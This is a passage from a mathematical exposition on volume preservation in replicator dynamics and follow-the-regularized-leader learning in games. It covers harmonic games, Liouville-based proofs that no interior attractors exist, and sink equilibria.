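
div F = ∂F₁/∂z₁ + … + ∂F_d/∂z_d.

Take a tiny box of starting states with its sides along the axes. The two ends of side i move at slightly different speeds, so side i grows at the relative rate ∂Fᵢ/∂zᵢ. The off-diagonal derivatives only tilt the box, which over a short time doesn't change its volume, just as pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways doesn't change the deck's volume. The box's volume therefore grows at a relative rate equal to the sum of these rates over all sides, which is the divergence of F.

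A larger set consists of many such boxes, and adding them up gives Liouville's theorem. If R(t) is the set of places that the starting states in R have reached by time t, then

(volume of R(t))' = ∫ div F, integrated over R(t).

The system z₁' = −z₁, z₂' = −z₂ has divergence −2, so the area of every set shrinks by a factor of e^(−2t). The system z₁' = z₁, z₂' = −z₂ has divergence zero. It stretches a square with sides parallel to the axes into an ever longer and thinner rectangle of the same area, so a flow can preserve volume while neighbouring orbits separate exponentially fast.

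The converse of the theorem also holds. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, point out that because the divergence is continuous, a flow that preserves the volume of every open set must have zero divergence everywhere.

### The proof for two players and for N

Hofbauer gives the simplest proof for two populations. Number the strategies from 0, use strategy 0 of each population as the reference, and set uᵢ = log(xᵢ/x₀) and vⱼ = log(yⱼ/y₀). These coordinates take every real value, and each choice of u and v corresponds to exactly one interior state. By the log-ratio law,

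uᵢ' = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₀

vⱼ' = (Bx)ⱼ − (Bx)₀.

The right-hand side of the first line depends only on y. Since yⱼ = e^(vⱼ)/(1 + Σ e^(vₖ)), where the sum is over all strategies except the reference, the right-hand side depends only on v. Similarly, the right-hand side of the second line depends only on u. The derivatives of uᵢ' with respect to uᵢ and of vⱼ' with respect to vⱼ are therefore zero for every i and j. These are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, so the divergence is zero, and by Liouville's theorem the flow preserves ordinary volume in the coordinates u and v.

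In Matching Pennies, with u = log(x/(1 − x)) and v = log(y/(1 − y)), the equations are u' = 2(2y − 1) and v' = −2(2x − 1). The coordination game has the same equations, but with a plus sign in the second. Near its fifty-fifty state, u' is about v and v' is about u, so a tiny square of starting states stretches in the direction u = v and narrows across it. After two time units the square is about 7.4 times as long and 1/7.4 times as wide, so its area is unchanged.

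The argument works for any number of players, because it needs only that a player's own mix has no effect on what that player's pure strategies earn. With N players, the log-ratio of strategy α to player i's reference strategy changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, which depends only on what the other players do. Player i's own coordinates are therefore absent from player i's equations, and the Jacobian's diagonal is again zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit the extension to N players to Ritzberger and Weibull (1995). They caution that some other two-player results fail with three or more players, because payoffs are then no longer linear in the state, but this argument doesn't need linearity. The payoffs may be any smooth function of the other players' mixes, and they may even change over time.

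Hofbauer calls systems of the form u' = f(v), v' = g(u) bipartite, and gives examples from outside game theory. Newton's equations of motion have this form when the forces depend only on position, because the rate of change of position depends on velocity and that of velocity depends on position. Some predator-prey models also have this form if no species competes with others on its own level of the food chain. Hofbauer suggests imagining an orbit of the two-population replicator equation as the path of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

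### From Akin's remark to every regularised learner

Ethan Akin discovered the result, which Hofbauer traces to a remark on the last page of Eshel and Akin (1983), *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions*. Its early form concerned the shares themselves. Hofbauer and Sigmund state it as saying that the flow in the interior is incompressible, up to a change in velocity.

With two strategies per side, the equations are x' = x(1 − x)a(y) and y' = y(1 − y)b(x), where a(y) is player 1's payoff from Heads minus the payoff from Tails, and b(x) is the same difference for player 2. Dividing both right-hand sides by P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) gives x' = a(y)/(y(1 − y)) and y' = b(x)/(x(1 − x)). Because P is positive at every interior state, this changes the speed along the orbits but not the orbits themselves. Neither rate now depends on its own variable, so the divergence is zero and the rescaled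 dynamics preserve volume.

Changing a flow's speed at each state is equivalent to changing how heavily area counts there. The divided flow preserves ordinary area in the square of shares, so the original flow preserves a weighted area, in which a small patch at (x, y) counts 1/P times its size. This weighted area equals ordinary area in log-ratio coordinates, since a small change dx in the share changes u by dx/(x(1 − x)). With more strategies, the weight is one over the product of all the shares.

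Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, remark that this unusual volume on the space of shares made Akin's result hard to generalise. They worked instead with the running scores that a learner keeps, in what is called score space, and studied a family of learning rules known as follow the regularized leader (FTRL). At each moment, an FTRL player uses the mix x that maximises

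Σ scoreᵢ xᵢ − h(x),

where h is a convex penalty that keeps the player from jumping straight to the strategy with the highest score. The penalty h(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ leads to exponential weighting and hence to the replicator equation. Each penalty gives a different path from scores to mixes.

The penalty drops out of the proof. The score of strategy α changes at a rate equal to the payoff of α. By the chain rule, the derivative of this rate with respect to the score of α is a sum over the player's strategies β:

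Σ_β (∂ payoff of α / ∂x_β) × (∂x_β / ∂ score of α).

The penalty affects only the second factor in each term, and the first factor is always zero because a player's payoffs don't depend on the player's own mix. FTRL therefore preserves volume in score space for every finite game and every penalty of this kind.

Score space has one redundant direction per player, because adding the same amount to all of a player's scores doesn't change the player's mix. Flokas and colleagues remove it by subtracting the score of a reference strategy, and show that the score differences also follow a volume-preserving equation as long as the mixes are interior. With exponential weighting, the score differences are exactly the log-ratios of each strategy's probability to the reference strategy's probability.

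A different penalty gives a different weight on the space of shares. Take h(x) = ½Σ xᵢ² and two strategies. If the score of Heads exceeds that of Tails by d, the player shows Heads with probability (1 + d)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. In the coordination game this gives x' = 2y − 1 and y' = 2x − 1 in the interior, so the divergence in the shares is zero without any weight. But all values of d above 1 correspond to the same pure strategy. A small patch of states around (0.6, 0.6) reaches all-Heads within about one time unit and then has zero area, while the scores keep growing and the patch in score space keeps its area. Flokas and colleagues contrast this collapse in finite time with exponential weighting, where a patch may shrink towards a pure state but never reaches it.

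### Which volume the dynamics preserve

A claim that the replicator equation preserves volume is thus incomplete without a definition of volume. Three measures are common. Euclidean volume counts every part of the space of shares equally. The proof uses log-ratio volume. The third measure lies between these two and comes from the Shahshahani metric, a way of measuring distance named after Siavash Shahshahani, in which a small change zᵢ in each share has squared length Σ zᵢ²/xᵢ. Akin's theorem about the steepest route up the payoff surface uses this distance.

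With two strategies, the weight on a small interval at x is 1 for Euclidean length, 1/√(x(1 − x)) for Shahshahani length and 1/(x(1 − x)) for log-ratio length. These weights are 1, 2 and 4 at x = 0.5, and 1, about 10 and about 101 at x = 0.99. The interval from 0 to 1 has Euclidean length 1, Shahshahani length π and infinite log-ratio length.

With two populations, the weight on a small patch is the product of the two players' weights. If the weight is ρ, the volume of the patch changes at the relative rate

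(1/ρ) × [∂(ρx')/∂x + ∂(ρy')/∂y].

Take each player's weight to be one over x(1 − x) raised to the power s, so that s = 0 is Euclidean, s = ½ is Shahshahani and s = 1 is log-ratio. Then the rate works out as

(1 − s) × [(1 − 2x)a(y) + (1 − 2y)b(x)].

For s = 1, the divergence is zero for any a and b. For the other two measures, it is zero only where the expression in brackets is zero. In Matching Pennies, a(y) = 2(2y − 1) and b(x) = −2(2x − 1), so the two terms in the brackets cancel. In the coordination game, b(x) has the opposite sign, so the two terms add up.

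| Measure | Matching Pennies | Coordination game | Coordination game at (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | −4(2x − 1)(2y − 1) | −1.44 |
| Shahshahani | 0 | −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) | −0.72 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replicator dynamics preserve all three volumes in Matching Pennies but only log-ratio volume in the coordination game. In the coordination game, Euclidean and Shahshahani volumes shrink where both players favor the same strategy and grow where they favor different ones.

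The equations for this game have an exact solution along the line x = y. After three time units, a tiny patch that starts around (0.6, 0.6) is near (0.986, 0.986). Its Euclidean area is then about 1/290 of what it was, its Shahshahani area is about 1/17, and its log-ratio area is unchanged. In log-ratio coordinates, the patch moves outwards without limit, at a speed that approaches 2 in each coordinate. It can do this without shrinking because the total log-ratio volume is infinite. A volume-preserving flow can therefore converge to a pure state, but not to a mixed one, as the next section explains.

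The three measures always agree at an interior rest point. Because x' and y' are zero there, the weight has no effect on the formula, and the rate equals the sum of the eigenvalues. At the fifty-fifty state of the coordination game, the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so the rate is zero by every measure. The agreement ends on the boundary, where the log-ratio weight is infinite. At all-Heads, Tails dies out at rate 2 in each population, so the Euclidean rate is −4.

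Differentiating the replicator equation directly in the shares, as a computer algebra system would, gives the Euclidean divergence. A non-zero result doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Harmonic games

Euclidean and Shahshahani volume depend on the game, and Legacci and colleagues worked out which games preserve the Shahshahani one. The answer is a class that Candogan and colleagues had defined earlier, for reasons that had nothing to do with dynamics. Pick any pure profile, meaning one pure strategy for each player. For every player and every alternative strategy, record how much that player's payoff would change if the player alone switched. A game is harmonic if these changes add up to zero at every pure profile:

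Σᵢ Σ_β [payoff to i after switching to β − payoff to i now] = 0.

At both-Heads in Matching Pennies, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2, so the changes sum to zero. They also sum to zero at the other three profiles, so the game is harmonic. The coordination game is not harmonic, because at both-Heads each player would lose 2 by switching, for a sum of −4.

Legacci and colleagues call a game incompressible if the Shahshahani divergence of its replicator equation is zero, and they prove that a finite game is incompressible exactly when it is harmonic. Their proof computes the divergence in coordinates. The log-ratio result offers a shorter way to see why it holds. A tiny patch keeps its log-ratio volume. Its Shahshahani volume is its log-ratio volume multiplied by the square root of the product of all shares of all players. The logarithm of each share grows at the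 strategy's excess payoff. So the Shahshahani volume changes at the relative rate

½ × Σᵢ Σ_β [payoff of β to player i − average payoff of player i].

At a pure profile, this rate is half the sum in the definition of a harmonic game. At a mixed profile, it is half the average of that sum over the pure profiles, weighted by their probabilities. So if the sum is zero at every pure profile, the rate is zero everywhere. Conversely, if the rate is zero throughout the interior, then by continuity it is also zero at the pure profiles, and the game is harmonic. For Euclidean volume in the shares (with one redundant share per player left out), the same steps without the square root give a rate twice as large, so harmonic games are also exactly the ones that preserve Euclidean volume.

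Among games with two players and two strategies each, only Matching Pennies satisfies the four conditions for a harmonic game, up to the scale of the payoffs, the labels of the strategies and any payments that a player can't influence. If player 1's stake rises to 3 while player 2's stays at 1, the game is no longer harmonic, because when both play Heads, player 1 would lose 6 by switching and player 2 would gain 2. Shahshahani volume then changes at the rate −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1), just as in the coordination game. The orbits are still closed loops around the centre, but each passes through regions where volume shrinks and regions where it grows. Changing the stakes doesn't affect log-ratio volume.

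Rock-Paper-Scissors between two populations is harmonic only if w = l. When both sides play Rock, their gains from every unilateral switch sum to 2(w − l). When one side plays Rock and the other Paper, the loser would gain w + 2l in total from its two switches and the winner would lose 2w + l, so the sum is l − w.

Candogan and colleagues proved that any finite game is the sum of a harmonic game and a potential game, and Legacci and colleagues recovered the same split from the geometry of the replicator equation. The rate at which Shahshahani volume changes is linear in the payoffs, and the harmonic part contributes nothing to it, so all of the change comes from the potential part. In the example with unequal stakes, the harmonic part is Matching Pennies with stakes of 2, and the potential part is the coordination game.

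Log-ratio volume is constant in every game, so it can be used to draw conclusions about all games but not to distinguish between them. Shahshahani volume can be used to distinguish games in which interests conflict in a balanced way from the rest. Legacci and colleagues also show that in these balanced games, almost every orbit keeps returning close to its start.

### When a population plays against itself

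The proof's one assumption fails in a one-population game because payoffs depend on the population's own mixture. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero, but they can be computed.

Again set uᵢ = log(xᵢ/x₀), so that uᵢ' = (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)₀. When uᵢ rises while the other log-ratios stay fixed, xᵢ grows at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and every other share xₖ falls at the rate xₖxᵢ. The derivative of (Ax)ᵢ with respect to uᵢ is then xᵢ[aᵢᵢ − (Ax)ᵢ], and the derivative of (Ax)₀ is xᵢ[a₀ᵢ − (Ax)₀]. The diagonal entry for strategy i is the difference between them. Adding up the entries for all strategies except the reference, and using Σ xᵢ = 1, leaves

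div = Σ xᵢaᵢᵢ − x·Ax,

where the sum now includes the reference strategy. Boone and Piliouras derive the same formula in a more general setting. The first term is what the population would earn on average if everybody met only their own kind, and the second is what it earns when individuals meet at random. Log-ratio volume grows where meeting one's own kind would pay better, and shrinks where it would pay worse.

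The diagonal payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors are zero, and the average payoff is (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). With w = 2 and l = 1, the divergence at the centre is −1/3, which equals the sum of the two eigenvalues found earlier, −1/6 ± 0.87i. At 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors it is −0.31. It is negative throughout the interior and approaches zero at the corners. With w = 1 and l = 2 the signs reverse. With w = l the divergence is zero everywhere, so the one-population equation preserves volume as well.

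Boone and Piliouras simulate the case w = l. They follow a square of starting states in log-ratio coordinates and plot it at times 0, 112 and 225. The time an orbit takes to go round depends on its distance from the centre, so the square winds into a long thin spiral. Its area, which they estimate by covering the points with small triangles, stays constant.

The sign of the divergence can differ between points in the same game. In Zeeman's game the diagonal payoffs are again zero and the average payoff is 3x₁x₂ − 5x₁x₃ + 8x₂x₃. The divergence is −2/3 at the centre, so volume shrinks around that attracting point, but it is close to +0.8 near the Nash equilibrium at (4/5, 0, 1/5).

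Orbits can converge even when volume grows. In the one-population coordination game, the diagonal payoffs are 1 and the average payoff is (2x − 1)², so the divergence is 4x(1 − x), which is positive at every interior state. All orbits except the one at rest at fifty-fifty still converge to all-Heads or all-Tails. Two nearby states on the same side of fifty-fifty move apart on the log-ratio scale as they go to infinity, but their shares of Heads converge.

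Since the shares sum to one, the formula can also be written pair by pair:

div = Σ xᵢxⱼ(aᵢᵢ + aⱼⱼ − aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs i < j.

This expression is a polynomial in the shares, and a polynomial that vanishes on an open set vanishes everywhere. Boone and Piliouras use this to show that a one-population game that preserves volume on an open set of interior states preserves it at all interior states. This happens exactly when aᵢᵢ + aⱼⱼ = aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ for every pair of strategies. The payoff matrix is then the sum of an antisymmetric matrix, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and a matrix with constant columns, which doesn't affect the motion. They call such games equivalent to zero-sum games.

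The condition also holds for some games that do not look zero-sum. Suppose a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b, and a defector does neither. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −c and the defector earns b. The payoffs b − c and 0 have the same sum as −c and b, so the game preserves volume. The logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls at the constant rate c, so every set of starting states moves along the log-ratio line without changing its length while defection takes over.

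Boone and Piliouras extend the condition to several populations whose members also play within their own population. The populations' divergences add up, and the flow preserves volume exactly when each internal game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, whatever the games between populations. One of their interpretations of an internal game is friction. A player who loses 1 whenever today's strategy differs from yesterday's is in effect playing a game against itself with payoffs of 0 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The formula gives this player a divergence of 1 − Σ xᵢ², so this kind of friction makes log-ratio volume grow.

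Even a small amount of play within each population breaks exact volume preservation. Suppose two populations play Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, and a fraction p of each individual's encounters are within their own population. The divergence at the centre is then −2p/3. With p = 0.1, a small set of starting states around the centre loses half its volume about every ten time units. The centre still doesn't attract, because although deviations that the two populations share die out at rate 1/6, differences between the populations grow at rate (1 − 2p)/6, which is 0.13 here. The centre attracts only when more than half of all encounters are within a population. Negative divergence at a rest point is necessary for exponentially fast attraction but, as this example shows, not sufficient.

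Recent work studies the volume-preserving one-population games when traits are continuous, such as body size. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, write a symmetric zero-sum game as a combination of copies of one simple game. This change of coordinates turns the replicator equation into a set of coupled oscillators with a conserved energy, like those of classical mechanics. The reduction is exact when the game can be written with finitely many copies and approximate otherwise.

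### Dividing growth by the average payoff

The proof also depends on the growth law. Maynard Smith proposed a version of the two-population equation in which each population's growth rates are divided by its average payoff:

xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]/(x·Ay + C)

yⱼ' = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]/(y·Bx + C).

The constant C is a background fitness, large enough to keep the denominators positive. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that this version also arises as a limit when people who consider switching strategies observe many others instead of one.

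Each rate now depends on the population's own mix, because x·Ay contains x. Differentiating in log-ratio coordinates gives the divergence as

−(variance of payoffs in population 1)/(x·Ay + C)² − (variance of payoffs in population 2)/(y·Bx + C)².

The divergence is never positive, and it is negative wherever some population's strategies earn different amounts. Hofbauer states that these dynamics contract volume. In Matching Pennies with C = 2, at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, player 1's strategies earn the same amount and player 2's earn 0.6 and −0.6. The payoff variances are therefore 0 and 0.36, and the divergence is −0.09.

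Log-ratio volume can shrink even when the centre doesn't attract, as in the coordination game. In that game both populations always have the same average payoff, so both equations have the same denominator. Dividing by a common factor changes the speed along each orbit but not the orbits, and the dynamics still preserve a volume with a suitably adjusted weight. For the same reason, dividing by the average payoff doesn't change the orbits of a single population.

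In a constant-sum game, where the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, the denominators move in opposite directions. The side that is doing badly has the smaller denominator and adapts faster. Let M = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) be player 1's average payoff in Matching Pennies, so that player 2's is −M. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from fifty-fifty, added over both players, changes at the rate

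−2M²/(C² − M²).

The quantity that the replicator equation keeps constant falls here, except where one of the players is at exactly fifty-fifty, and orbits cross those lines without stopping. All interior orbits therefore spiral into the centre. According to Hofbauer, interior equilibria of constant-sum games in general attract every interior orbit under these dynamics.

Linearisation wouldn't have revealed the inward drift in Maynard Smith's version. Hofbauer notes that at an interior equilibrium, its eigenvalues are the replicator eigenvalues multiplied by a constant. In Matching Pennies they are purely imaginary for both equations, and near the centre the drift is much slower than the rotation.

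Maynard Smith's denominator is one of many possible factors. If a positive factor f multiplies a population's growth rates and depends only on that population's average payoff, the population contributes f' times its payoff variance to the divergence, where f' is the slope of f. Volume therefore shrinks if f decreases with average payoff and grows if f increases with it. A constant factor preserves log-ratio volume, even if it makes one population evolve faster than the other. Hofbauer adds that for some factors the interior equilibria are unstable and almost all orbits go to the boundary.

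## What volume preservation rules out

If a state attracts its whole neighbourhood, a small ball of starting states around it must shrink towards a single point. When separate populations play each other, the ball's log-ratio volume can't change, so no interior equilibrium can attract its whole neighbourhood. The same argument rules out attracting loops and other attracting closed sets in the interior, and it applies to every FTRL rule as well as the replicator equation. The argument fails at the boundary, where log-ratio volume is infinite, and every attractor of these dynamics touches the boundary.

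### No attractor in the interior

Suppose a closed set A of interior states is asymptotically stable under the multi-population equation. A could be one mixed equilibrium, a closed loop or a whole region. Since A does not touch the boundary, its log-ratio volume is finite. We can surround A with a slightly larger closed region B that also does not touch the boundary and is small enough that every orbit starting in B converges to A. B has more volume than A.

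Because A is stable as well as attracting, the flow eventually carries all of B into any given neighborhood of A, however small, and keeps it there. As the neighborhood shrinks to A, its volume approaches the volume of A, which is less than the volume of B. B would therefore have to lose volume, which the flow doesn't allow.

Flokas and colleagues prove the same result for every FTRL rule with a slightly different argument. Orbits that start near A but outside it would stay forever in a region of finite volume. In a volume-preserving flow, almost all such orbits keep returning close to their starting points, so they can't converge to A.

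Running time backwards is equivalent to multiplying every payoff by −1, and the resulting game preserves volume too. So no closed interior set can repel all the states around it either.

Hofbauer describes the absence of interior attractors as the dynamic counterpart of a result by the economist Reinhard Selten (1980). Selten showed that no mixed strategy is an ESS in contests where the two sides have different roles, such as owner and intruder. Suppose that the incumbents at an equilibrium randomise when they are owners, and that mutants always use one of the incumbents' options as owners but behave like everyone else as intruders. Owners only meet intruders, and all intruders behave alike, so the mutants earn exactly what the incumbents earn, whoever the opponent is. An ESS must do strictly better than such mutants when the opponent is a mutant, so the incumbents' strategy is not an ESS.

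### Equilibria in which only some strategies are in use

A partially mixed equilibrium lies on the boundary, and all its neighbourhoods have infinite log-ratio volume, so the argument above doesn't apply directly. Flokas and colleagues instead apply it to a smaller game. They call a penalty steep if its slope becomes infinite as a share goes to zero, as it does for exponential weighting. Under a steep penalty, faces are invariant, so an equilibrium that attracted its neighbourhood in the full space would also attract its neighbourhood within the face spanned by its strategies. But on that face it is an interior state of a smaller game whose dynamics also preserve volume, so it can't attract its neighbourhood there.

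For example, suppose each player in Matching Pennies has a third option, keeping the coin in the pocket, which always gives its user a payoff of −2 and the opponent 0. This option always does worse than the other two, so its share shrinks to zero along every interior orbit. This leaves ordinary Matching Pennies, and play ends up circling the fifty-fifty state without converging to it.

With the quadratic penalty, which isn't steep, a share can reach zero and later become positive again. For such penalties, Flokas and colleagues assume that at every equilibrium the unused strategies earn strictly less than the used ones, which is true in almost all games. Near the equilibrium, the scores of the unused strategies then fall behind at some minimum speed c. If the slopes of the penalty never differ by more than G, the learner drops these strategies within time 2G/c. From then on the players play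 the smaller game, where the equilibrium is interior and can't attract.

An asymptotically stable state must therefore be pure and a strict equilibrium. A pure state that isn't an equilibrium is unstable. If it is an equilibrium but some player has an equally good alternative, every mixture of the two options is a rest point, so the state has other rest points arbitrarily close to it and cannot attract all nearby states. Strict equilibria are attracting, so the asymptotically stable states under FTRL are exactly the strict Nash equilibria.

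Flokas and colleagues also extend the argument to sets, showing that with a steep penalty, every asymptotically stable set contains a pure profile. Suppose an asymptotically stable set S contained none, and take the smallest face that S touches. S can't touch the boundary of that face, because the boundary consists of smaller faces. So the part of S on this face lies in the face's interior and is asymptotically stable in the game restricted to that face, which volume preservation rules out.

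### Orbits that still converge

In the coordination game, the volume argument fails at the boundary because the states in which both players choose Heads more than 99% of the time have infinite log-ratio area. The flow carries this region into a part of itself that also has infinite area, so every orbit that starts there can converge to all-Heads even though the flow preserves area.

In this game almost every interior orbit converges to all-Heads or all-Tails. The exceptions start on the line x + y = 1. From (0.8, 0.2), player 1 moves away from Heads at an initial rate of 0.192, player 2 moves towards it at the same rate, and both approach fifty-fifty. A single orbit can therefore converge to a mixed equilibrium that isn't asymptotically stable.

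The interior states from which play converges to a given interior equilibrium have zero total volume. Let W be the set of states whose orbits converge to the equilibrium without leaving a fixed small ball around it. After a long time, all but a negligible volume of W lies within any given smaller ball. The flow preserves volume, so W has at most the volume of every smaller ball, and therefore zero volume. Any other orbit that converges to the equilibrium eventually enters W, so its starting state lies in a set obtained by running W backward for a whole number of time units. There are countably many of these sets, each with zero volume, so together they have zero volume.

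Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, analyse an example in which the convergence is also very slow. Three players each choose 0 or 1. All three earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If all three choose 1 with the same probability w, they stay equal, and

w' = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is positive except at 0, ½ and 1. From w = 0.1, play converges to the mixed equilibrium at ½. Near ½, the distance d to the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about d², so getting within 0.01 takes roughly 100 time units. From w = 0.51, play moves away from ½ and ends with everyone choosing 1. The mixed equilibrium therefore attracts orbits on one side of the diagonal and repels them on the other.

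### Paired eigenvalues and three strategies per player

With two populations, the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium come in pairs, λ and −λ. Volume preservation alone requires only that they sum to zero. Hofbauer lists the possible non-zero eigenvalues as real pairs ±k, imaginary pairs ±iω, and groups of four, ±a ± ib. All except the imaginary pairs give a growing solution. With three players, the pairing can fail. If each plays the coordination game with both of the others, the eigenvalues at the fifty-fifty state are 2, −1 and −1.

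When all the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium are imaginary, the linearized equation does not determine whether the equilibrium is stable. With two strategies per player, the orbits around such an equilibrium are closed loops, and it is stable. Hofbauer found that this is usually not true with a third strategy.

With three strategies per player the interior has four dimensions, and there are two imaginary pairs, ±iω₁ and ±iω₂. To a first approximation the state rotates in two separate planes at once, at a constant radius in each. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the squares of the two radii. Provided the two frequencies aren't in a simple ratio, Hofbauer changes coordinates to remove every term that has no lasting effect on the radii, and the leading terms that remain are

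ρ₁' = ρ₁(aρ₁ − 2bρ₂)

ρ₂' = ρ₂(−2aρ₁ + bρ₂),

where a and b depend on the payoffs. The factors of −2 come from volume preservation. The area of a disc is proportional to its squared radius, so the flow has to preserve area in the plane of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and with these factors the divergence is zero.

Whatever the signs of a and b, some orbits move away from the equilibrium. If a is positive, states with ρ₂ = 0 spiral outwards in the first plane, and a positive b has the same effect in the second plane when ρ₁ = 0. If both are negative, both radii grow along the line aρ₁ = bρ₂. Hofbauer computed a and b and found that they are non-zero for generic payoffs. By a theorem of Floris Takens, the full equations behave near the equilibrium like the simplified ones. With three strategies each, a mixed equilibrium is therefore generically unstable even when its eigenvalues are all imaginary. Some orbits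 may still spiral into it, for instance in one plane while others spiral out in the other.

A simulation can easily miss this instability. Along the first plane, 1/ρ₁ falls at the constant rate a, so an orbit that starts ten times closer to the equilibrium takes about a hundred times as long to get away. Near a saddle, starting ten times closer only adds a fixed delay. Hofbauer's simulations confirmed the outward movement, but he warned that one has to be patient to see it.

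Zero-sum games are an important exception to the generic result. A constant of motion keeps orbits near an interior equilibrium, even if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number. Hofbauer left open whether any other games with more than two strategies per player have stable, isolated interior equilibria. Some orbits can also stay near an unstable equilibrium. When a is close to zero, Hofbauer expects a positive volume of orbits to remain near the equilibrium forever.

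Mutation, or players who anticipate each other's moves, would generally shift the eigenvalues to the left and make such an equilibrium attracting. Hofbauer expects its basin of attraction to be small because the nonlinear terms still push orbits outwards.

### Three strategies in a single population

The replicator dynamics of a single population can have an interior attractor, so volume in log-ratio coordinates does not rule one out. But with three strategies and payoffs given by a matrix, Dulac's criterion, which weights area differently, rules out attracting periodic orbits.

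Let y₁ = x₁/x₃ and y₂ = x₂/x₃, with logarithms u₁ and u₂. Subtract the third strategy's payoffs from those of the other two, so that cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − a₃ⱼ. Dividing all the rates by x₃ changes the speed along each orbit but not the orbit itself, and gives

u₁' = c₁₃ + c₁₁y₁ + c₁₂y₂

u₂' = c₂₃ + c₂₁y₁ + c₂₂y₂.

Now count each small patch of the (u₁, u₂) plane with weight e^(αu₁ + βu₂), for constants α and β still to be chosen. The weighted area of a patch changes at the relative rate

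αu₁' + βu₂' + c₁₁y₁ + c₂₂y₂.

We can choose α and β so that the terms in y₁ and y₂ cancel, leaving D = αc₁₃ + βc₂₃, which is the same at every interior state.

The flow carries the region inside a closed orbit onto itself, so the region's weighted area can't change. If D isn't zero, the area would have to change, so there are no closed orbits. If D is zero, closed orbits are possible, but none can attract its neighbours, because the ring between the closed orbit and an orbit spiralling towards it would lose area. If the equations for α and β have no unique solution, the interior rest points are either missing or fill a line across the triangle. There are no closed orbits in either case, since a closed orbit has to surround a rest point.

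For Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs w for a win and −l for a loss, D = l − w, and closed orbits exist only when w = l. In Zeeman's game, log-ratio area shrinks around the centre but grows near the equilibrium at (4/5, 0, 1/5). Weighting the area with α = 3 and β = 2 gives D = −2, so the weighted area shrinks everywhere and there are no closed orbits.

Linear payoffs are essential here. If l = 1 and the reward for winning is w = 0.99 + |z|², where |z| is the distance from the centre, then the divergence from the centre rises when |z| is below 0.1 and falls when |z| is above 0.1. Orbits near the centre move outwards and orbits further away move inwards, so an attracting loop lies in between.

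Because the state moves in a plane, excluding attracting loops leaves few possibilities. An interior orbit can converge to a rest point, lie on one of a band of closed loops, or approach a circuit of edges, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors with w < l. In Zeeman's game almost every interior orbit converges to the centre or to all-1, and the one orbit that converges to (4/5, 0, 1/5) separates the two basins. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, credit Zeeman (1980) and Immanuel Bomze (1983) with classifying all the phase portraits that can arise with three strategies. The literature on games with more than three strategies is sparse. Yin and colleagues classify the four-strategy games that are equivalent to zero-sum games and in which no strategy dies out, and find exactly five types.

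### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

When separate populations play each other, a single state attracts only if it is a strict equilibrium, and many games have none. In those games, the long-run outcome is a larger set of states, which must contain pure profiles. A natural way to look for this set is to start from the pure profiles and check which ones players would leave.

The preference graph of a game has one node for each pure profile. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, and it points to the profile where that player earns more. In Matching Pennies the arrows run in a circle through all four profiles. In the coordination game they all lead to all-Heads or all-Tails. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which arrows lead from any member to any other, in one or more steps, and no arrow leads out. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced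 the notion in 2005. Matching Pennies has one sink equilibrium, the whole circle, and the coordination game has two, each a single strict equilibrium.

The span of a set of profiles consists of all mixed states that put probability only on those profiles. For example, the span of all four corners of a square is the whole square, while the span of three corners is the two edges that join them.

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested in 2019 that sink equilibria are good stand-ins for the attractors of the replicator equation. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames turned this into two conjectures in 2023. The weaker one is that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. An attractor here is an asymptotically stable set that contains no smaller asymptotically stable set. The stronger conjecture is that the attractors are exactly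 the spans of the sink equilibria. Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, the proof needs only volume preservation and the invariance of faces.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, extend this link to a wide class of FTRL rules. On the edge between two neighbouring profiles, only one player's mixture varies, and the flow follows the arrow. An attractor that contains the start of an arrow must therefore contain its end. They also show that, with a steep penalty, if an attractor contains a set of profiles in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows, it contains the whole span of the set.

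The second result also uses the volume argument. If an attractor contained all the edges of a face but not the whole face, the states on the face that never approach the attractor would include a closed set in the face's interior that repels all nearby states. This set would attract them if time were reversed, which volume preservation forbids. In Matching Pennies, the arrows connect all four corners, so the only attractor is the entire square.

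### Why the arrows are not enough

Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted both conjectures. Their counterexamples use a "local source", a state in the span of a sink equilibrium where, within some smaller part of the game, the players gain by switching to any strategy they aren't using.

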